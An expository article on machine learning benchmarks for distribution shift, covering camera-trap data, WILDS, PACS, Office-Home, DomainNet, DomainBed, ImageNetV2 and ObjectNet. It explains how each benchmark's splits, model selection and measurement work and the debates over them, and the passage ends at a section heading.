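# Benchmark Collections of In-the-Wild Distribution Shifts

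## What a distribution shift benchmark measures

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model learned from and the data people later test or use it on. In statistics, a distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs and how often each answer is right for it. A benchmark is a shared dataset with a set scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on equal terms. Most benchmarks draw their training and test examples from a single pool. A distribution shift benchmark separates them by a factor that matters in practice, such as the hospital that made a scan or the year someone wrote a text, and measures how much worse a model does on examples that differ from its training data in this way.

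In wildlife monitoring, for example, ecologists leave heat- or motion-activated cameras ("camera traps") in the wild, sometimes hundreds for one study, and end up with more photographs than biologists can easily sort by hand. They would like to train a classifier, a model that labels each photo (here, with the species), on pictures from a few pilot locations and then use it everywhere else. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) introduced a dataset to test that plan, with 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, each labeled as one of 15 animal classes or as empty. Each camera stays in place, so its pictures share a background. The light, vegetation, viewing angle and mix of species differ from one camera to the next.

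The pictures from each camera in this dataset form a *domain*, a set of examples that share a source and that researchers treat as one distribution. The record of which camera took which picture is *metadata*. The *split* is the rule that assigns each picture to the training set, the validation set (for choosing between versions of a model) or the test set. Beery and colleagues picked nine cameras at random for testing only and kept one more for validation. They trained on pictures that the other ten cameras took on even-numbered days and tested on pictures those ten took on odd-numbered days. The score on the odd-day pictures measures *in-distribution* (ID) performance, because the model trained on pictures from the same cameras. The score on the nine new cameras measures *out-of-distribution* (OOD) performance.

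Neither the ID score nor the OOD score is much use alone. A poor OOD score might only mean that animals are hard to identify at night, so it needs to be compared with the ID score, which measures how hard the task is without the shift. Small choices in the split affect this comparison. Beery and colleagues assigned alternate days to training and testing because a cut at a single date would have put different seasons, with different vegetation and animals, on either side, and the supposedly unshifted test would have contained a shift too.

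### What ordinary training picks up

Most of the models in question come from *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which is the formal name for ordinary training. Given $n$ training examples with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, ERM looks for the model $f$ with the smallest average loss,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. The camera appears nowhere in this formula. Suppose that most of the bobcats in the training set happen to walk past the same rocky slope. Then "rocky slope means bobcat" lowers the average loss, and nothing in the formula favours the shape of the animal over the slope.

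A feature has a *spurious correlation* with the label when it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a common example, in which a network learned from pictures of cows mostly on green pasture and then failed on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches. Beery and colleagues show the same failure in a commercial image tagger. It was 99% confident that a picture taken in an alpine meadow showed a cow, but for a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore and not cow.

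A random split hides all this. Shuffling the camera-trap pictures before dividing them puts pictures from every camera in both sets, so the rocky slope predicts the label as well in testing as in training. The problem is worse because the cameras fire in bursts of up to five frames about a second apart, so near-copies of one picture would land in both sets. Storkey and Sugiyama, in *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift*, pointed out that random splitting implicitly assumes that future data will match the training data, which is the very point at issue.

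*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a simpler example, a toy task in which a network has to tell stars from moons. Three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position in the image, which happens to correlate with the category. The network learned to use position, but its score on a test set from the same pool couldn't show this, because all three rules score well there.

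### Domains as a mixture

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets from fields such as ecology and medicine, put the camera-trap situation into a general form. Every example has an input $x$, a label $y$ and a domain $d$. Each domain has its own fixed distribution $P_d$. The training data and the test data are both mixtures of these distributions, with different weights:

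$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{test}} P_d.$$

The weight $q_d$ is the share of the data that comes from domain $d$. Only the weights differ between training and test. With three imaginary cameras, the main cases look like this:

| | Camera A | Camera B | Camera C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Test data after a random split | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
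| Test data, domain generalization | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Test data, subpopulation shift | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Test data, hybrid | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In *domain generalization*, none of the test domains appear in the training data. The ecologists face this problem. The usual score is average performance on the new domains. In *subpopulation shift*, every test domain appears in the training data, and only the proportions change. Typically, the training data for a filter for abusive comments include comments that mention each religious or ethnic group, but some groups are mentioned rarely, and a filter with good average performance can still do badly on comments that mention them.

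For subpopulation shift researchers usually report the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, called *worst-group accuracy*. That can look like a moral choice, and partly it is, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, set out a mathematical reason as well. Suppose nobody knows the test proportions in advance and the aim is to do well under the least favourable ones. Write $R_g(f)$ for the expected loss of model $f$ on group $g$, and $\beta_g$ for that group's share of the test data. The total loss is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average can never exceed its largest member, so

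$$\max_{\beta} \sum_g \beta_g R_g(f) = \max_g R_g(f).$$

A model performs worst when all the data comes from its worst group. Its performance on that group is therefore a lower bound on its performance under any mixture of groups, as long as no new groups appear.

Many real problems are not purely domain generalization or purely subpopulation shift. A camera may have supplied only a dozen of the thousands of pictures in a training set, so it is technically a training domain but is close to an unseen one in practice. Data can also have two kinds of domain. In Koh and colleagues' example of satellite images, the test years are new but the world regions also appear in training, so the task combines domain generalization over time with subpopulation shift over regions. Papers also use the terms differently. Yang and colleagues count groups with no training examples as a type of subpopulation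 shift, while Koh and colleagues would call this domain generalization.

Any two distributions fit the mixture formula, since one can call the training data domain 1 and the test data domain 2. The formula becomes informative with the further assumption that the test domains resemble the training domains closely enough for some of what a model learns to carry over, and Koh and colleagues chose their datasets with that in mind. Assuming that each $P_d$ stays fixed is also a simplification. A single camera records different vegetation in March and in September, and anyone who cares about the difference has to treat each combination of camera and season as a domain.

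### Covariate, label and concept shift

An older set of terms describes a shift by which part of the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ has changed, regardless of the data's sources. The terms are based on two ways of factoring that distribution, $p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$.

*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, while the correct label for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons, where the animals look different but their labels don't change.

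*Label shift* is a change in how common each label is, $p(y)$, while the distribution of examples within each class stays the same. In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) describe a model that learns to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays taken in summer, when the disease is rare, and is then used in winter, when it is common.

*Concept shift* is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, so that the same input should get a different label. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of patchy shadows on a chest X-ray, which a radiologist might have attributed to bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and to COVID-19 afterwards.

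Field data mostly do not fit these definitions neatly. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers disagreed about what each term meant and which term to use for each kind of shift, and proposed stricter definitions that depend on causal direction. They reserve covariate shift for tasks where the input determines the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They use label shift for tasks where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms.

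Camera traps fit this scheme poorly. The animal produces the picture, so the label comes first, and a new background changes $p(x \mid y)$. Under the scheme's definitions, this is concept shift if the species frequencies stay the same, even though the meaning of "bobcat" has not changed. At individual cameras, the frequencies change too. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention such double changes only for completeness, because they considered them rarer than the other shifts and so hard that they were impossible to solve. In field data, the double change seems closer to the normal case. Most later authors use looser definitions, under which a new background is covariate shift.

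Measuring concept shift requires comparing $p(y \mid x)$ at the same $x$ before and after the shift. This is impossible if a new camera produces pictures unlike anything in the training set. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that when training and test inputs fail to overlap in this way, the usual measure of concept shift can take arbitrary values, and no amount of data will determine it. They instead use entropic optimal transport to match training inputs with nearby test inputs, then compare the labels across each matched pair. This works, but the result depends on what counts as "nearby", which is hard to define for photographs.

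Some shifts are impossible for any method to handle. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a case where the pictures stay the same but every cat is now labeled "dog" and every dog "cat". Without new labels, nobody could distinguish this case from one with no shift. A useful benchmark therefore needs a shift that lowers models' accuracy but still leaves something stable for them to learn.

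### Altered, assembled and found shifts

Benchmark builders obtain distribution shifts in three ways. The first is to alter existing data, for example by adding noise or blur to photographs, pasting birds onto new backgrounds, or recolouring digits. Colored MNIST, which recolours handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, shows how much control this gives. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes how to build it. The builders label the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flip each label with a probability of 25%. They then colour each digit red or green so that colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another of the same size, and 10% in the test set.

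A model that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in both training and test. A model that uses only colour is right 85% of the time in training but 10% of the time in the test, and ERM will favour colour because it is more accurate in training. The builders can also choose the type of shift. The standard version has a concept shift, because the relation between image and label changes, while *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) constructs a variant with only covariate shift by selecting which images to keep. When a model fails on such data, the cause is known. Whether success on altered data carries over to shifts that nobody designed is still an open question, and Koh and colleagues warn that it need not.

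Another way to build a benchmark is to combine unlike sources, for instance by training on sketches and cartoons and testing on photographs. The images are real artefacts and the gap between them is wide. But the sources differ in many respects at once, and few people outside research need a photo classifier trained only on sketches and cartoons. Field data can also be combined this way. *WildIng* (2026) pairs the Southwestern camera traps with a collection from the African savanna, for a model meant to handle changes in geography. The two collections differ in landscape and in their lists of animal classes (16 in one, 46 in the other).

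The last way is to find the shift in data that someone collected for a practical purpose, using metadata to divide the data into domains. The twenty cameras are an example. Their differences occur naturally, and an ecologist with a new camera faces the same kind of difference. However, light, angle, vegetation and species mix all change together, so a drop in accuracy alone does not show which change caused it. Domains can also only follow distinctions that somebody recorded, so the data can't be split by camera model if no one noted it.

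Researchers' choices also shape benchmarks built from naturally occurring shifts. Beery and colleagues used cameras from a single region so that the animals and plants would stay broadly the same. They also checked that the overall mix of species was similar at the familiar and new cameras, so species frequencies are unlikely to explain much of the performance gap between them. If they had used cameras from several continents, or split the photographs by date, the benchmark would have measured something else.

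## Artistic-style image collections such as PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet

Until 2017, researchers mostly tested domain generalization on photographs, such as pictures of office objects taken with different cameras. In *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) argued that this was too easy, because ordinary deep networks already coped with much of the difference between photo collections, and poorly motivated, because anyone short of photographs can usually collect more. They proposed testing across a wider gap, using photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, such as dogs.

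PACS stands for photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch, the dataset's four domains. It has seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person), which its sources had in common. The photos came from Caltech256, Sketchy and Google Images, the paintings and cartoons from Google Images, and the sketches from Sketchy and TU-Berlin. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) reports 1,670 photos, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches.

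To check that the gap was wider, Li and colleagues compared models trained within a domain with models trained only on the other domains. The average drop was 20.2% on PACS and 10.0% on VLCS, an older benchmark that combines four photo collections.

Office-Home and DomainNet were originally built for *domain adaptation*, a related task in which the learner also gets unlabeled images from the test domain. Researchers withhold those images when they use the collections for domain generalization. Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017) introduced Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects, in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They took art and ordinary photos from sites such as DeviantArt and Flickr, clip art from clip-art sites and product pictures from Amazon, and filtered the results by hand.

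Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, built DomainNet because existing datasets were small and methods already scored around 90% or more on several of them. They searched the web for a class name plus a domain name, such as "aeroplane painting", and downloaded 1.2 million images. Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours filtering these, and the team kept the 423,500 images that two annotators both accepted. For the sixth domain, they took 500 drawings per class from the online game *Quick, Draw!*.

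Researchers often test on these style collections alongside others that contain only photographs. TerraIncognita is a smaller version of Beery and colleagues' camera-trap data, with four camera locations as its domains. In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) defined domains by context instead of style. They searched for phrases like "dog sitting on grass" and kept 232,400 of more than a million images.

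| Collection | Domains | Classes | Images | Photographs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | 7 | 9,991 | no |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product, real-world | 65 | about 15,500 | no |
| DomainNet | clip art, infographic, painting, quick drawing, photo, sketch | 345 | about 0.6 million | no |
| VLCS | the photo collections VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09 | 5 | 10,729 | yes |
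| TerraIncognita | four camera locations | 10 | 24,788 | yes |
| NICO++ | ten contexts shared by all classes (grass, water, dim light and so on), plus ten specific to each class | 80 | 232,400 | yes |

### Leaving one domain out

The usual protocol for these collections is *leave-one-domain-out*. On PACS, with sketches as the test domain, it works like this:

1. Set the sketches aside and pool the other 6,062 images.
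2. Split the pool at random into a training part and a validation part. Li and colleagues used 90% for training and 10% for validation.
3. Take a network that somebody has already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and continue training it on the training part. This is called *fine-tuning*.
4. Use the validation part to choose between versions of the model.
5. Measure the chosen model's accuracy on the sketches.
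6. Start again with photos as the test domain, then paintings, then cartoons, and average the four accuracies.

Li and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early deep network, with plain ERM and got 54.1% accuracy on sketches, 63.1% on cartoons, 63.3% on paintings and 87.7% on photos. The average was 67.1%, compared with 69.2% for the specialized method they proposed.

The 87.7% and the 54.1% come from two models with different training sets, so the gap between them does not show how much worse a single model does on sketches than on photos. The average also includes no in-distribution score, so it does not measure a drop in performance.

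Zhang and colleagues also object that this protocol tests each model on only one unfamiliar domain, though a model in use may encounter many. They regard the protocol as a compromise that researchers accepted because PACS has only four domains and DomainNet only six. On NICO++, they could train a single model on six contexts and test it on the other four.

### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published results for more than thirty domain generalization algorithms. Most seemed to improve on earlier ones, but the papers differed in their networks, data and how they chose settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reran the comparison under equal conditions. Its software, DomainBed, covered seven datasets: PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita, DomainNet, Colored MNIST, and Rotated MNIST, where each domain is a different angle of rotation.

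They tested nine algorithms. One was ERM, and the others all try to exploit the domain labels:

- Group DRO gives more weight to the training domains with larger errors.
- Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains.
- MLDG rehearses the transfer from some training domains to others.
- CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN push the network towards internal features whose distribution is the same in every domain.
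- IRM (invariant risk minimization) looks for features on which one and the same classifier is best in every training domain.

Each algorithm has *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that are chosen before training starts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations per algorithm and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations. The table gives accuracy on the unseen domains, averaged over the seven datasets.

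| How the researcher chooses the model | ERM | Lowest of the nine | Highest of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on held-back images from the training domains | 67.0% | 65.5% (Group DRO) | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Best when each training domain in turn is left out (cross-validation) | 63.8% | 61.1% (C-DANN) | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Best on images from the test domain ("oracle") | 68.9% | 68.2% (DANN) | 69.4% (MMD) |

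No algorithm beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average, whichever model selection method was used. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ERM with the best previously published averages on four datasets, and ERM was higher on all four. On PACS it reached 85.7%, against a previous best of 84.5%.

They credit the strong baseline to a larger network (ResNet-50), heavy random alteration of the training images, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. They caution that some older methods might outperform the baseline again with the same improvements, and a few did beat it on single datasets, such as Mixup, which beat ERM by 1.5 points on Office-Home. But training an ordinary model well could have achieved much of the apparent progress in domain generalization.

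### Why choosing the model is part of the problem

Choosing hyperparameters is harder in domain generalization than in ordinary machine learning. The test domain is supposed to be unknown, so the validation images cannot come from the same distribution as the test images, as they ordinarily would.

IRM's score on Colored MNIST depended heavily on which images researchers used to choose the model. When the relation between colour and label reversed in the test domain, IRM scored 10.1% if they chose the model on training-domain images and 65.2% if they chose it on test-domain images, with the same 20-trial search. Validation on the training domains favours a model that relies on colour. Researchers who validate on test-domain images can see that the relation has reversed, but the model was supposed to handle that change without this information.

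Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore do not accept oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark. They report it with a label, and with a limit of 20 looks at the test domain per algorithm. Their main recommendation is that anyone who proposes an algorithm should also say how to choose its hyperparameters, because every method of choosing rests on an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains. Validation on the training domains assumes that the two are similar. Cross-validation over domains assumes that all of them, including the unseen one, are draws from some common pool of domains. That is a lot to assume with three training domains, and with only two, as on Colored MNIST, ERM's score fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. This one dataset accounts for most of the fall in ERM's average. (WILDS takes another route and supplies a validation set from further unseen domains.)

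Noisy scores make peeking more tempting. Zhang and colleagues measured how much ERM's accuracy on PACS varied for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The standard deviation was 0.8 points across random seeds and about 1 point across the last ten saved versions of the same model. On NICO++, the figures were 0.1 and 0.2. In DomainBed's training-domain comparison, CORAL was the best method on PACS and beat ERM by 0.3 points.

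### What the network already knew

DomainBed standardized how to tune a model but did not address its pretraining. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that a network pretrained on ImageNet's labeled photos has in effect already been trained on some of the "unseen" domains.

Their test compares fine-tuning with *linear probing*, which freezes the network and retrains only its last layer. Linear probing relies on what the network learned from ImageNet, while fine-tuning makes more use of the benchmark's own training domains. With PACS photos as the test domain, linear probing scored 97.7% and fine-tuning 97.4%, so training the whole network on paintings, cartoons and sketches gave no benefit over retraining the last layer. With sketches as the test domain, linear probing scored 45.9% and fine-tuning 77.1%, so the training domains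 clearly mattered. On Office-Home, linear probing averaged 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%.

Yu and colleagues cite another possible explanation, that fine-tuning can damage features that were already good. But in most of the domains they checked, linear probing did relatively better the more closely the images resembled ImageNet, which fits their own explanation. They recommend starting from a network that learned from images without labels (*self-supervised* pretraining), or from no pretraining at all. With self-supervised pretraining, fine-tuning was again ahead of linear probing on Office-Home, by 57.3% to 43.4%. Self-supervised pretraining reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it, since the network has still seen many photographs. Models trained on web images, which include many cartoons and sketches, have the same problem on a larger scale.

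Yu and colleagues also object to testing each model on a single domain. Even under DomainBed's rules, a researcher can quietly narrow the range of hyperparameters to values that suit the test domain, but this is harder to do for several domains at once. On one group of three NICO++ domains, oracle selection raised accuracy by 1.26 points when each domain had its own model and by 0.72 points when one model was used for all three.

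They then reran ten algorithms with both changes, using several test domains wherever a dataset had enough. With a self-supervised ResNet-50, RSC rose from seventh place to second and Fishr fell from third to eighth. These changes in rank exaggerate the differences in performance, because only 1.4 points separated fourth place from tenth.

SWAD, which looks for solutions where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss, came first on every leaderboard and beat ERM by 3.3 points under both the old protocol and the new one with ResNet-50. The method that most reliably beats ERM on these datasets is therefore a general improvement to training and does not work by comparing domains.

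### The same question for video, sound and text

Methods that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound, went through a similar cycle some years later. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, built MMDG-Bench to do for these methods what DomainBed had done for image methods. It compares nine methods, including ERM, on six datasets covering three tasks (recognizing actions, diagnosing motor faults and judging sentiment). It uses identical splits for every method and selects models on the training domains. They trained 7,402 networks for the study.

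One of its datasets, HAC, shows humans, animals and cartoon characters performing the same seven actions, a style shift much like the one in PACS. With video and sound as inputs and cartoons as the test domain, ERM scored 53.4% and the best specialized method 55.8%. A model trained directly on the cartoon domain scored 88.5%. Extra inputs did not reliably help. Adding optical flow, which records movement between frames, lowered ERM's average on HAC from 68.9% to 67.9%.

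Dong and colleagues conclude that specialized methods bring only marginal gains over ERM. That fits HAC and sentiment analysis, where the best method was ahead by about one point, but it understates the gains on the motor data, where the MOOSA method scored 78.2% against ERM's 69.9%. The evidence is stronger that no method is best on every task. MBCD was the best method on kitchen videos with sound but came last on the motor data, slightly below ERM, so testing it on only one task could mislead a researcher.

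### What a photo-to-sketch shift can show

Few working systems encounter shifts in artistic style. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz object that a person who wants to classify cartoons should collect and label a few cartoons. They suggest shifts between hospitals or between cities as more useful tests.

Li and colleagues argued that some kinds of image are too scarce to collect. This is plausible for the work of a single painter but less convincing for sketches. Sketches are the largest of the four domains in PACS, and DomainNet later added 172,500 drawings from one online game.

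A PACS score is a poor predictor of performance under other kinds of shift. An accuracy of 79% on sketches gives no estimate of accuracy at a new hospital, and method rankings do not transfer reliably even within DomainBed, where CORAL was the best of the nine methods on PACS but scored below ERM on TerraIncognita.

Style collections are easier to justify as experiments. Unlike a move to a new camera location, a switch from photo to sketch changes one broad thing, the manner of depiction, by a large amount and leaves the meaning of the labels the same. A sketch loses most of the colour and texture but keeps the outline, so a model that fails on it probably relied on colour and texture. A large drop in performance can also make real differences between methods easier to distinguish from noise.

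Zhang and colleagues give part of this argument a mathematical form. Write $\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{te}}$ for a model's error on the training and test domains, $M_{\text{cov}}$ for the size of the covariate shift and $M_{\text{cpt}}$ for the size of the concept shift. Under mild conditions on the loss, they prove that

$$\varepsilon_{\text{te}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{tr}} + M_{\text{cov}} + M_{\text{cpt}}^{\min}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{te}} \ge M_{\text{cpt}}^{\max} - M_{\text{cov}} - \varepsilon_{\text{tr}}.$$

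"Min" and "max" are the smaller and larger of two measurements of concept shift, one on the training inputs and one on the test inputs. The second inequality covers cases like the swapped cat and dog labels, where every model that fits the training data must do badly on the test data. Zhang and colleagues therefore want a benchmark to have a large covariate shift and a small concept shift.

PACS has enough estimated covariate shift but too much estimated concept shift. Its covariate shift is 0.33, close to the 0.34 of NICO++, but its concept shift is at least 0.43, compared with 0.15 for NICO++. The concept shift estimate comes from training one model on the source domains and another on the target domains, then counting how often the two disagree. A model that has never seen a sketch will disagree with one that has, even though "giraffe" means the same thing in photos and sketches. At least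 part of the 0.43 is therefore probably the failure to generalize that PACS is meant to measure, rather than concept shift.

These collections also isolate style less cleanly than the argument in their defence requires. The domains of PACS come from different sources, so framing and choice of subject can change along with style. In Office-Home, the product pictures have no background, and the art domain combines sketches, paintings and ornaments.

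The highest achievable scores are also unknown. On DomainNet's quick drawings, ERM reached 12.8% over 345 classes after training on the other five domains, and none of the eight specialized methods got above 14%, even with oracle selection. All nine methods may be inadequate, or many of the drawings may be unrecognizable to any model that has not trained on similar ones.

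## New test sets for ImageNet, from ImageNetV2 to ObjectNet

Researchers must train a new model for each test domain to get a score on PACS or DomainNet. Another group of test sets keeps ImageNet's class labels but uses newly collected images, so anyone can run an existing ImageNet model on them without retraining it.

Standard ImageNet has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Most papers report accuracy on the validation images, so that score serves as the in-distribution comparison. If a new test set covers only some of the classes, researchers compute the ImageNet score on those classes too. Accuracy here means *top-1* accuracy, the share of images for which a model's best guess matches the label.

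| Test set | New images | Classes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | photos from a repeat of the original collection | 1,000 | 10,000 in each of three versions |
| ObjectNet | household objects in unusual positions | 313, of which 113 are in ImageNet | 50,000, of which 18,574 are in the shared classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | 1,000 | over 50,000 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions | 200 | 30,000 |
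| ImageNet-A | photos that a particular network got wrong | 200 | 7,500 |

### Repeating ImageNet's collection

By 2019, researchers had been tuning models against the same validation images for almost a decade, so high scores might partly reflect adaptation to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building ImageNetV2, a test set as similar to the original as they could make it. They searched Flickr, as ImageNet's builders had, and kept to photos from a similar period. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to do the original job of selecting, from a grid of 48 images, those that show a given class.

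At least ten workers saw each image. The share who selected it is its *selection frequency*, a rough measure of how clearly the image shows its class. Recht and colleagues also measured selection frequencies for original validation images by mixing them into the grids. For the main version of ImageNetV2, they matched the distribution of selection frequencies in each class to that of the original images. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images would come from that range. They also built two easier versions from the same candidates, and removed incorrect images from all three by hand.

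| Version | Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency (the main version) | same distribution as the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | the ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

ImageNetV2 is a new test set for ImageNet, built by closely following the original collection process. Crowd workers judged whether each candidate image showed a given class, and the image's selection frequency is the share of workers who said it did. The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, and the main version of ImageNetV2, called MatchedFrequency, was sampled to have a similar distribution. Most models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on MatchedFrequency than on the original validation set. The best model fell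 from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference into three parts. Write $L_S$ for a model's error on the old test set and $L_D$ for its expected error on the distribution behind that set, with $S'$ and $D'$ for the new ones:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{adaptation}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}$$

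Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 images the 95% margin of error is at most one point. Recent models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, although adaptation to the old test set should hurt them most, since their designers had the most opportunity to tune on it. Across the models, new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, and the ranking barely changed. Adaptation that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount would still fit this pattern, but Recht and colleagues thought a difference in distribution was more likely, with the new images slightly harder than the old. Accuracy is sensitive to such differences, since the average varies by 14 points between the three versions even though all use correctly labeled Flickr photos from one pool.

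### The dispute over selection frequency

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the new images were harder because their selection frequencies did not really match those of the old ones, since ten workers give only a noisy estimate. They compare the problem to matching fair coins with trick coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time and seem to match the trick coins, though ten more flips would usually show that it is fair.

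The Flickr candidates included many poor pictures of their class, while the ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter. A candidate that eight of ten workers selected is therefore more likely to have been lucky than an ImageNet image with the same result. Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case, in which true selection frequencies follow beta distributions (a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Matching with $n$ workers per image then produces the mixture

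$$p_{\text{V2}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s).$$

With ten workers and $\alpha = \beta = 2$, 29% of the supposedly matched set still follows the distribution of the raw Flickr pool.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per image. The average was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new images were less clear after all. Both averages were higher than in the original study, probably because of stricter worker screening, but the bias also appears in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

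They next estimated what the drop would have been with properly matched images. Reweighting ImageNetV2 by the new measurements reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for the remaining noise lowered the estimate to 4.6, and a fitted statistical model lowered it to 3.6 (±1.5). The bias therefore explains about half of the drop on the most direct calculation and about 70% on the one that relies most on modelling. Correcting for the bias also removed the clear advantage of newer models. In Engstrom and colleagues' own comparison, each point gained on ImageNet had corresponded to a gain of 1.13 points on ImageNetV2, and after the correction it corresponded to 1.01 (±0.09).

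Some of the remaining drop may also be an artefact. Two groups of workers, years apart and perhaps with different standards, have approved the original images, while only one group has approved the new ones. Recht and colleagues had already attributed the drop to harder images, so the two studies disagree less than they appear to from their numbers. The correction doesn't change any model's score on ImageNetV2, but it makes that score much weaker evidence that models fail on new images of equal difficulty.

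### Objects photographed at home

People choose which photos to share on Flickr, so chairs in those photos usually stand upright in tidy rooms. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) avoids this bias by using photos that Mechanical Turk workers took in their own homes, following instructions. For each photo, a phone app assigned a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations, and showed the object's intended position with an animated box. Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photos. They provided no training set, and the licence forbids training on the images.

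Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet models from 2012 to 2018 on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet images of the same classes. Newer models did better on both sets, but the gap didn't close.

Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the controls. For ResNet-152, a widely used deep network, accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst backgrounds, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. These figures probably overstate the effects, because Barbu and colleagues ranked the conditions separately for each class before averaging. With only about 40 photos per class in each room, some rooms will look better than others by chance.

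The ObjectNet team also made an exception to their own licence and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the photos. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight photos per class, and to 50% with 64. On eleven other datasets, eight images per class had raised accuracy by an average of about 37 points. ObjectNet's difficulty therefore goes beyond an unfamiliar look that a model can learn from a few examples, though retraining more than the last layer might have helped further.

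Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, offers another explanation. ImageNet photos often show one object close up, while ObjectNet photos often include several, and a model that names the table instead of the teapot on it is marked wrong. He drew boxes around the labeled objects in all 18,574 photos of the shared classes and ran models on only the boxed areas. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole photos. In Borji's own runs, whole-photo accuracy was lower than they had reported, and cropping raised it by 20 to 30 points. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%.

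Cropping gives the model the object's location, which it wouldn't have in use. Cropping also shows that a good part of the drop comes from difficulty finding the object, not from difficulty recognizing it at an odd angle. But Borji calculates that even adding 25 points to the best original result would leave a gap to ImageNet. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports results on both whole and cropped photos for a family of models with more pretraining, and the improvements follow the same trend on both.

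### Sketches and other renditions
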